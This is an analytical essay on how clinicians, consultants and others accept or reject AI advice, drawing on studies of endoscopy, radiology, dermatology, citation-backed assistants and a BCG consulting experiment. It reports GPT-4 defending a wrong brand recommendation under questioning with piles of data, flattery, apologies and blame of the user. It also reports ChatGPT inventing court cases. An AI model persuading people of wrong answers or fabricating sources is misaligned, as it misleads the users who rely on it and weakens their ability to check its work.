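Experts resisted wrong suggestions about as well as non-experts did, but they accepted fewer of the right ones. When the AI contradicted an expert's first answer, the expert switched in 28 percent of cases, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. These figures give the experts a d′ of almost exactly 0, meaning they did not distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, compared with about 0.3 for the non-experts.

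However, the experts' RSR comes from only 18 decisions, and the gap in RAIR could easily be due to chance. The researchers describe four of the endoscopists as experts, but the experts' share of the decisions is closer to what would be expected from six people.

The study also reports that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer that the AI agreed with (p = 0.042). This result depends on five decisions by experts and six by non-experts, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06. A second look at the video could have changed the endoscopists' minds, so the result is weak evidence that they distrusted the AI.

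The results still make the experts' reluctance hard to defend. The AI contradicted them in 75 cases and was right in 57 (76 percent), but they kept their first answer in 54 of the 75. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 74 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 85 percent of the time. In interviews afterwards, many endoscopists could explain rejecting a suggestion only by saying that it had not felt right.

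The steadiness of the AI's on-screen highlighting was a more useful clue. Sometimes the AI highlighted an area continuously for more than three seconds, and sometimes the highlighting flickered. It was steady in 82 percent of the cases where endoscopists switched to a right answer, but in only 37.5 percent of those where they switched to a wrong one. An endoscopist who trusted steady highlighting more might therefore have become more selective about the AI's advice without learning anything new about the disease.

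Experts can also be better judges of advice and still be biased against AI. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine rated the quality of advice about a case. Radiologists rated inaccurate advice 1.0 point lower than accurate advice, compared with 0.4 points for the other doctors. But radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when they believed it came from an AI, and this penalty was about the same for accurate and inaccurate advice. In signal detection terms, the radiologists had a higher d′ and a stronger bias towards rejection. However, the experiment measured these differences in ratings, and a doctor can rate advice poorly and still be swayed by it.

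### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested discounting on a much larger scale in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various abnormalities from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

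The AI used an algorithm from 2019 and was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4.0 percent.

Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3 percent. The radiologists did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and worse when it was uncertain, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

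To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information:

final log-odds = 0.26 × the AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds of the radiologist's own judgement

Log-odds express probabilities in a form that lets independent pieces of evidence be added together. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give both terms a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist working alone puts the chance of disease at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply those odds by six. The correct answer is odds of 6 to 4, or 60 percent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only about 32 percent.

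The AI sometimes made radiologists worse because they treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray they were reading. Underweighting the AI's evidence can't explain this harm on its own. In the researchers' model, someone who only underweights that evidence still moves in the right direction, so any change of decision is an improvement.

If a radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow, an AI probability of 30 percent may be a reason for doubt, because the AI analysed the same shadow and still gave only 30 percent. When the condition is rare, the radiologist can mistake that prediction for evidence of it, because 30 percent seems high. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although the researchers' model implied that they should have lowered them. Discounting the AI therefore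 reduced the benefit radiologists got from its good evidence and did not protect them from its ambiguous predictions.

About 48 percent of the radiologists did better with the AI. Yu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more. Similarly, in experiments by Sieck and Arkes, students made better use of the equation once they had a more realistic view of their own performance.

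The AI in this experiment gave probabilities without arguments, and experts may discount a fluent argument less than a probability alone. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues doesn't show whether they do, because it didn't record what the radiologists thought before they read GPT-4's arguments.

### When experts are right to discount advice

An expert who is more accurate than an adviser should give the advice less weight. For numerical estimates, statistics provides an exact rule. If *E* is the expert's typical error, *A* is the advice's typical error, and the two sets of errors are unrelated and average out to zero, then:

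best weight on advice = *E*² ÷ (*E*² + *A*²)

If the advice's errors are as large as the person's own, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5, and if they are twice as large, it falls to 0.2. By this rule, the weights of 0.15 to 0.30 that professionals gave in Logg and colleagues' study would have been right only if the advice's typical error was about 1.5 to 2.4 times their own. That is conceivable for a specialist with inside knowledge of cyber sanctions, but not for someone guessing how much a stranger in a photograph weighs.

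The calculation changes when experts and advisers rely on the same evidence and so tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of *r* between their errors, the rule becomes:

best weight on advice = (*E*² − *rEA*) ÷ (*E*² + *A*² − 2*rEA*)

| Typical size of the advice's errors | Best weight, unrelated errors | Best weight, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the expert's | 0.2 | 0 |
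| Same as the expert's | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the expert's | 0.8 | 1 |

An expert may therefore be right to ignore a less accurate adviser who has seen only the same evidence. Likewise, if the adviser is much more accurate, the expert's estimate may add nothing to the adviser's.

Experts have a stronger case for relying on their own judgement when they have private information. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a patient with an abnormality above one without it. The AI alone scored 0.85, and the best combination of its prediction and the radiologist's judgement scored 0.88, so copying the AI would have discarded useful information. But the radiologists should have given the AI's evidence full weight when combining it with their own, rather than the 0.26 they gave it.

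Private information justifies rejecting advice only in cases where that information is relevant. A doctor who knows that a patient has had part of a lung removed has good reason to overrule an AI that reads the missing tissue as disease, but no reason to doubt what the AI found in the next patient. Experts who are using private information should therefore reject some suggestions firmly and accept others readily. If an expert gives every suggestion the same reduced weight, overconfidence or general distrust is a more likely explanation.

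Jackson and colleagues argue that people who already perform well have less to gain from advice. Whether this applies to experts depends on how they compare with the particular AI, not with novices. The endoscopy experts were somewhat more accurate than the non-experts when working alone, but both groups were less accurate than the AI.

Experts also need to know how accurate their own judgement is. Sieck and Arkes think it is reasonable for people to base the decision to use an aid on their confidence in their own judgement, as long as that confidence is justified. Someone who wrongly believes they are right 90 percent of the time will turn down an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, and will think the decision sensible.

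### Discounting an AI that keeps improving

The cost of indiscriminate discounting grows as an AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person adopts the AI's answer in a fixed share *s* of disagreements, whether or not it is right. If the person is right with probability *p* when working alone and the AI with probability *a*, then:

final accuracy = *p* + *s* × (*a* − *p*)

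The person gains only a share *s* of the AI's advantage. The table shows what happens to an expert who is right 70 percent of the time when working alone and adopts the AI's answer in 30 percent of disagreements.

| AI's accuracy | Expert's accuracy with the AI | Difference from the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.0% | +7.0 points |
| 70% | 70.0% | 0 |
| 85% | 74.5% | −10.5 points |
| 95% | 77.5% | −17.5 points |

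Discounting the weakest AI's advice saves the expert from most of the harm. Once the AI becomes more accurate than the expert, the same habit makes the expert miss much of the benefit. An expert who formed the habit while using an early system may not notice the change, especially in work where people seldom learn the right answer. Even regular feedback may not be enough, since the students in Sieck and Arkes's first experiment remained overconfident after learning the right answers.

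An expert who rejects advice more selectively does better, but must be more selective as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose the expert is right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, only the expert will be right in 35 and only the AI in 285. Even if the expert catches all 35 AI errors, rejecting more than 35 of the 285 right corrections, or about 12 percent, would make the pair less accurate than the AI alone. The experts in the endoscopy study rejected 72 percent of right corrections.

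For this reason, some researchers question whether experts should review every case. The endoscopy researchers suggest that "blind trust" in the AI might improve results, and estimate that it would have led to right answers in about 16 percent more cases. That figure leaves out the cases in which endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong. With those included, the net gain would still have been about 11 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

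These calculations count every mistake as equally bad. If a wrong AI recommendation could kill a patient while rejecting a right one leads only to another blood test, a hospital may reasonably accept many needless rejections to catch one error. In the example above, if each of the 35 AI errors did ten times as much harm as each rejected correction, catching all 35 would be worth rejecting all 285. Letting the AI decide cases alone would remove that protection, and people would be least likely to see the errors it made with the most confidence.

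## How explanations and citations change what clinicians accept

The endoscopists who overruled an AI had little to go on, because it had highlighted an area without giving reasons. In experiments, reasons and sources have often helped clinicians accept good advice. They have done much less to help clinicians recognize bad advice, and have sometimes made it more convincing. In principle, reasons should make experts' resistance more selective, because a false diagnosis should come with a weak argument or a source that doesn't fit, and a specialist should be better than most people at noticing. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make an AI's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

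### An assistant that cites its sources

Chanda and colleagues tested physicians with CORA, an LLM-based assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, picks an answer and shows the passages it cites. The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions.

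For each question, the physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. CORA offered no argument, so the experiment tested the effect of sources rather than fluent prose. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong, and the physicians never learned which ones were.

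The 46 physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8 percent when they worked alone to 82.6 percent with CORA. Thirty-seven improved and one got worse. When only CORA was right at first, physicians switched to its answer in 110 of 171 decisions, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 64.3 percent. When only the physician was right at first, they kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 64.6 percent.

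These rates give a d′ of about 0.7, compared with roughly 0.4 in Berger and colleagues' pooled data. The physicians were therefore fairly selective, but they gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted.

The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so second thoughts could have produced some of the changes. The other decisions suggest that second thoughts produced few of them. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong, no physician switched to the right answer. In the 473 where both were right, physicians abandoned the right answer only 6 times. These decisions can't fully replace a control group, because an AI that agrees with a physician may discourage the physician from reconsidering.

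### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The averages conceal a large split, which depends on what the physicians thought of the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched when only CORA was right (RAIR) | Kept own answer when only the physician was right (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

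Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but almost never when no citation did. In signal detection terms, the main difference was in response bias. Physicians were more willing to accept CORA's answer, right or wrong, when a citation seemed to support it (c ≈ −0.6) than when none did (c ≈ +0.9, a strong lean towards rejection).

The physicians' judgements of the citations were only modestly informative about whether CORA's answers were right. The published figures imply that physicians thought the citations supported about 81 percent of its right answers and half of its wrong ones (46 of 92). The researchers point out that no source could truly have supported an incorrect answer, so all 46 of those judgements must have been mistaken.

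A cited passage can seem to support an answer because it is accurate and on topic. Suppose an AI recommends doxycycline for acne in a pregnant patient and cites a guideline statement that the drug works well for acne. The statement is true, but it doesn't address pregnancy, when doctors usually avoid the drug. A dermatologist who knows the statement is true may feel that the answer has passed a check.

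Physicians also seem to have given too much weight to whether a citation appeared to support CORA's answer. Leaving aside cases in which both were wrong, CORA was right in 84 percent of the disagreements where a citation seemed supportive, and the physicians switched to its answer in 75 percent. Where no citation seemed supportive, CORA was right in 67 percent and the physicians switched in 25 percent. By being cautious about apparently unsupported answers, they kept 23 right answers but missed 33 corrections. CORA was right 87.5 percent of the time overall, so the physicians would have scored higher on these questions by copying it.

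The gap in RSR is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it is based on only 48 decisions. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value well below 0.001, and the 95 percent confidence intervals (17 to 53 percent and 79 to 100 percent) are far apart. But the intervals are wide, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

It is much less clear that convincing citations caused physicians to switch answers, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers had them. A physician who was unsure of an answer may have rated the citations more generously and also been more willing to switch. Some questions may have had a tempting wrong option that plenty of text seemed to support. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone already leaning towards that answer could have read the passages as supporting it. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would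 pair right and wrong answers with supporting sources, sources that only match the topic, contradicting sources or no sources.

The study differed from ordinary practice in ways that could push the result in either direction. Physicians had to judge every passage, which busy doctors might not do. But they didn't see the names of the guidelines, and a respected name could make a citation more persuasive. The questions were also drawn only from those for which CORA had classified its search results as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set.

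### Earlier experiments that varied the explanation

Before LLMs became common in clinics, several teams randomized explanations. Most used image-reading systems that are now old. Their results are useful mainly as history, but they can show cause and effect, which the CORA experiment can't.

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and other University of Michigan researchers asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions they showed the clinicians came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray behind the prediction. For a biased model, the map might highlight an irrelevant feature such as low bone density.

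Clinicians were 73.0 percent accurate without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points was not significant (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so heat maps may have reduced the harm by as much as two-thirds, or not at all. Jabbour suggested that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before they can use it. If a heat map highlights the bones, it shows that the model relied on that area, but clinicians still have to recognise that the bones are a bad basis for diagnosing pneumonia.

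In a 2024 study of 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two ways for an AI to explain its advice on chest X-rays. One drew a box around the suspicious part of the X-ray, and the other showed a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. When the AI was right, doctors were 92.8 percent accurate with the boxes and 85.3 percent accurate with the comparison image. When it was wrong, they were 23.6 percent accurate with the boxes and 26.1 percent accurate with the comparison image, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

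Doctors also went along with the boxed advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. The radiologists did rate right advice 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 0.4 points for the other doctors. But every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more errors without one.

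Explanations can also add very little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans in three stages. They were 82.5 percent accurate alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 percent once they also saw an image-based explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### Written reasons and pictures

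A written explanation can argue for an AI's conclusion, which a heat map can't do. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. They saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, or both.

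Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions when averaged over right and wrong advice. Written explanations mostly made participants more willing to agree with the AI. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants who saw only text were more accurate than either of those groups because they still followed the AI's advice.

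Three radiologists had scored how much accurate information each explanation contained, separately from whether the AI's diagnosis was right. When the diagnosis was wrong, participants were about 10 percent more likely to agree with the AI if they saw a largely accurate written explanation than if they saw no explanation. For example, the AI might correctly describe a shadow at the base of the lung but name the wrong disease. Someone who checks the description against the X-ray will find that it is true, just as a dermatologist can confirm a cited passage that doesn't settle the question.

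Participants preferred the written explanations, which misled them most. About 39 percent ranked these first, against 7 percent for heat maps alone. They also judged the AI to be 17 percent less accurate with heat maps than with text, although it was equally accurate with both. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), a study of 116 clinicians, likewise reports that adding reasons to an AI's diagnosis raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. The fact that people prefer an explanation, or trust the AI more because of it, is not good evidence that the explanation helps them catch errors.

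The combination of text and heat map did better, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. People may have compared the heat map with the text and noticed when the AI described one part of the lung but highlighted another.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues offers more encouraging evidence about written reasons. One group of radiologists worked without AI, and the others saw AI output in one of three randomly assigned formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or GPT-4's step-by-step arguments.

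| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges separate wrong diagnoses by whether the explanation also contained errors. The step-by-step format looks much safer than the list, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians spot mistakes. But radiologists who saw almost no explanation followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who read the full step-by-step reasoning. On these figures, the reasoning neither helped radiologists spot wrong diagnoses nor made those diagnoses more persuasive.

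The step-by-step group did better partly because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes in that format. Its advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which the formats were all right or all wrong, but this also removed many of the cases in which the format could have made a difference.

The list's poor result is surprising because doctors learn to list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness. A radiologist who doubts a single diagnosis has to think of another, but one who sees five may choose among them even if the true disease is missing. The list also resembles the work of a careful colleague, which may have made its first item more credible.

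### Lay people given reasons and sources

Lay people are also more likely to accept an answer that comes with reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an LLM's answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column below gives d′, calculated from the rates of agreement.

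| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values reflect the choice of questions, which covered facts that fewer than half of people knew, so many participants probably already believed the wrong answer. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When participants saw an explanation without sources, they rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

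Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on such explanations. A lay person can catch this kind of error with simple arithmetic.

Sources lowered lay people's agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, but CORA's physicians accepted wrong answers more often when a source appeared to support them. The links in the lay experiment led to real web pages that mostly contained accurate information, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. CORA's physicians saw only the passages the AI cited for its own answer. Lay participants opened a source in about 28 percent of cases where a wrong answer came with links but no explanation. If the whole drop came from those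 cases, agreement in them must have fallen by about 36 points.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison between clinicians and the public. In it, 623 lay people judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They saw an AI's verdict either alone or with a heat map, similar images or an LLM's explanation. The LLM's explanation produced the largest gain and the largest loss of the four formats, raising lay people's accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. The verdict alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong.

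Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease. Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever type of explanation came with them, and the researchers describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". In an article by Columbia DBMI, Xu's department, Xu says that an expert can compare an explanation with existing knowledge, while a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence.

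But the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Working alone, they named the right disease first only 11.5 percent of the time. Each saw about two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. If they did as well on those as on the rest, the whole group had only about 44 right answers for the AI to overturn, spread over four types of explanation. A physician who switched from their own wrong diagnosis to the AI's would also have shown no change in accuracy. The result is compatible with strong resistance but doesn't establish it.

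A group of 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, which makes the comparison fairer. The share of people who were right only when the AI was right was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). That measure mixes deference with skill, because someone who could never have solved the cases the AI got wrong counts as deferential even if they ignored the AI. Seeing the AI's answer first increased physicians' deference most, by 19 points, when an LLM explained the answer. That figure is only a rough estimate because there were about 19 physicians in each combination of format and order.

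### Why a plausible reason can persuade an expert

A radiologist's report describes what is visible on a scan and what it suggests, and the doctor who ordered the scan usually acts on it without repeating the analysis. This works because the radiologist is trained, has looked at the image and is responsible for mistakes. The written explanations that Kayser and colleagues used came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so they used the same vocabulary and expressed doubt in the same way. A doctor could easily trust them as much as a radiologist's report.

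The resemblance is misleading because the AI chooses a diagnosis first and then generates an explanation to go with it. The model used by Kayser and colleagues worked this way, and Xu and colleagues had an LLM explain a diagnosis that another system had already made. In one case, the AI had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the LLM wrote that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but unusual moles can be asymmetrical too. Such an explanation draws attention to the features that fit the diagnosis and leaves out those that don't.

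An explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to come with an explanation that good. Lay participants who read explanations without sources rated those for right and wrong answers equally, so these explanations gave them no evidence of which answers were right. Experts can notice differences that lay people miss, but the physicians who used CORA still saw support for half of its wrong answers.

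Checking more thoroughly takes time. Kayser's participants spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 42.8 seconds with a written one, so they took only about seven extra seconds to read the text and compare it with the image. Chanda and colleagues expected their session to last 20 to 30 minutes, which allows less than two minutes per question to answer, judge up to five passages and answer again. A physician may have to look up the rest of the guideline to find out that a passage omits an important exception.

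Most of that work finds nothing wrong when the AI is usually right. The average cost of catching an error is:

minutes per error caught = minutes per check ÷ (share of answers that are wrong × share of errors that a check exposes)

CORA was wrong 12.5 percent of the time. At that rate, if each check takes two minutes and exposes half of the errors, a physician spends 32 minutes checking for every error caught. If only 2 percent of answers are wrong, catching one error takes 200 minutes. A physician with a full waiting room may reasonably decide to read the citation, see that it concerns the right disease, and move on.

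## Consultants, analysts, lawyers and programmers checking AI output

A physician between patients may have a minute or two to check an AI's citation. Consultants and lawyers often have hours or days, and they check whole documents, such as client recommendations or court briefs. The extra time should help them catch errors. But a longer document gives an AI more room to argue, and good writing can make a flawed analysis look finished.

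### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which accepts about 1 percent of applicants. The researchers and senior BCG staff designed one business case to be beyond GPT-4's ability, and 373 of the consultants worked on it.

Each consultant had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words advising the chief executive of a fictitious clothing company which of its three brands to invest in to increase revenue. They received a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the right answer. According to Harvard D3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the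 crucial point in the interviews.

The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts. Other BCG consultants and business students then rated how coherent and persuasive each memo was, without knowing which brand was correct.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
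| Average time spent | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence of all memos (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Coherence of wrong memos | 5.3 | about 7.1 | about 6.8 |
| Coherence of right memos | 6.0 | about 6.7 | about 7.4 |

The approximate figures add the researchers' adjusted estimate of GPT-4's effect to the average for consultants without AI.

Most consultants working without GPT-4 solved this case, so consultants clearly had the skill to do it. That makes it a better test of overreliance than the X-ray task, on which qualified radiographers barely beat guessing. Together, the two groups with GPT-4 were right about 65 percent of the time, 19 percentage points less often than the group without it (rough 95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 28 points).

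Each consultant answered the case only once, so we can't calculate relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of right answers that people keep when the AI is wrong. But the group averages do give a minimum for the harm:

share of otherwise correct consultants who went wrong with GPT-4 ≥ (84.5 − 65.2) ÷ 84.5 ≈ 23 percent

This figure is a minimum because GPT-4 may also have helped a few consultants who would have chosen the wrong brand without it. Each consultant it helped would offset one more whom it misled.

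On this case, consultants who received the introduction to writing prompts did about 11 points worse than those who had only GPT-4, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The firm's think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute, reports that even participants who had heard that the tool might give wrong answers did not challenge its output.

The coherence ratings suggest that a second reader would have struggled to catch the errors. Wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored about 7, while right memos written without it scored 6. A manager who compared the two by the quality of their arguments would tend to choose the wrong memo. The graders could not have done better, because the researchers asked them to rate the reasoning and presentation, not to look for the right answer. A manager who had read the interviews might have noticed what the wrong memo left out.

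Consultants with shorter tenure were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand. That estimate covers all three groups together, so it doesn't show that experience protected anyone from GPT-4's mistake. All the participants were early in their consulting careers, and none were lay people.

The other 385 consultants worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, which GPT-4 could do well. Their quality scores averaged 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with it, and 5.9 with both AI and the introduction. Rejecting all of GPT-4's help would therefore have helped consultants on the brand case but hurt them on the shoe. No consultant did both tasks, so the experiment measures how much overreliance on one wrong answer hurt performance, but not how selectively any consultant relied on GPT-4. It also tested only one kind of flaw, an omission, and consultants might have caught an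 arithmetic mistake more often.

### Challenging GPT-4 in the chat

Some of the consultants did question what GPT-4 told them, so the BCG Henderson Institute's remark can't be true of everyone. Steven Randazzo and colleagues analysed those conversations in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, they studied 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's recommendations on the clothing brands. The consultants did this within the chat, in ways such as asking GPT-4 to clarify or justify a suggestion, pointing out an inconsistency, or disagreeing with it.

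When consultants questioned it, GPT-4 mostly kept its original recommendation and argued for it more intensely, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". Its first response was usually to add statistics and other supporting information. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of unrequested data and analysis. If the consultant pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises of greater effort. After still more questions, the replies combined a growing range of appeals.

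The researchers sorted these appeals into the three categories of Aristotle's rhetoric:

- Appeals to credibility (ethos) included visible calculations and apologies that treated an error as minor. In one reply, GPT-4 blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data.
- Appeals to logic (logos) included comparisons, precise-looking figures and new framings of the same analysis.
- Appeals to emotion (pathos) included agreeing with the consultant, echoing the consultant's wording and writing "we", as if the two were partners.

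When a model responds to an objection with an apology or a phrase such as "You are correct", a consultant who skims the reply can easily think the model has corrected its answer, even if the final recommendation is unchanged.

The extra information could have been persuasive in itself, since Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's advantage over human persuaders largely to how much information it supplied. It also adds to the work of checking. A consultant who questions one figure and receives ten more has eleven to verify, and still has to read the interview notes.

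The number of consultants who took part in these exchanges is less clear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts it at 244, the same number who used GPT-4 on the brand case. The 72 may be the members of that group who tried to validate GPT-4's answers. The 4,339 prompts that the researchers logged fit this reading, since they average about 18 each for 244 people. For 72 people the average would be about 60, which is a lot for a task that took about half an hour. If this reading is right, roughly 70 percent of the consultants with GPT-4 never challenged it in a way that the researchers counted.

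The study is a close reading of conversations and did not randomly assign consultants to push harder or more gently. Consultants had no reason to continue once GPT-4 conceded, so the longest exchanges are bound to be those in which it kept defending its answer. That alone could explain some of the association between harder questioning and stronger defence. We would want a model to defend a right answer, but the conversations all concerned one difficult case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, so they can't show whether it defended right answers more firmly than wrong ones.

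The commentator Stephen Downes also objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may not have one correct answer. Consultants who worked without AI chose the same one of three brands 84.5 percent of the time, far more often than if they had chosen arbitrarily. This partly answers the second objection, although people with similar training can share a mistake. Downes is right about the age of the model. A newer one may give way more readily or argue more skilfully, and we can't predict which from conversations with GPT-4.

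Downes also notes that LLMs imitate how people respond when someone asks them to validate an answer. This seems to me the most useful of the objections for

 interpreting the conversations, because a request for justification invites one. A junior analyst whose manager asks "Why this brand?" will also give reasons for it. Asking "What in the interviews counts against this brand?" is a different request, and the answer is easier to compare with the source.

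### What analysts and programmers can check against

Financial and intelligence analysts do work much like that in the brand case, since they also have to reconcile figures with what people have told them. The closest evidence on intelligence work is the forecasting experiment in which national security professionals heavily discounted advice from both algorithms and people. But the advice was only a number, without a written assessment, cited reports or answers to their questions.

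Analysts also have fewer ways to settle a disagreement. In the brand case, the file contained the decisive evidence. An intelligence analyst may have only fragments of the evidence and, like the political forecasters Kahneman and Klein describe, may not get quick feedback.

Programmers have an advantage in checking AI output because they can run the code. If a program crashes or returns the wrong total, a persuasive explanation from the AI does not change that result.

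However, a test covers only what someone thought to test. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to remove duplicate customers from a database, and the AI writes code that treats two people with the same name as one. If the same AI also writes the tests, it may build the same assumption into them. Every test then passes, and the company loses the records of real customers. A programmer who knows the business would see the problem at once by looking at the deleted records, but has little reason to look when the tests pass.

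Security flaws are harder to find this way, because a vulnerable program can do everything its users want until somebody attacks it. A reviewer has to read the code and know what to look for, which puts the programmer in nearly the same position as the analyst.

### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers suing an airline over a client's injury filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up (*Mata v. Avianca*). The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

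Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal cases involving material invented by AI. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It leaves out mere allegations and can't include inventions that nobody noticed.

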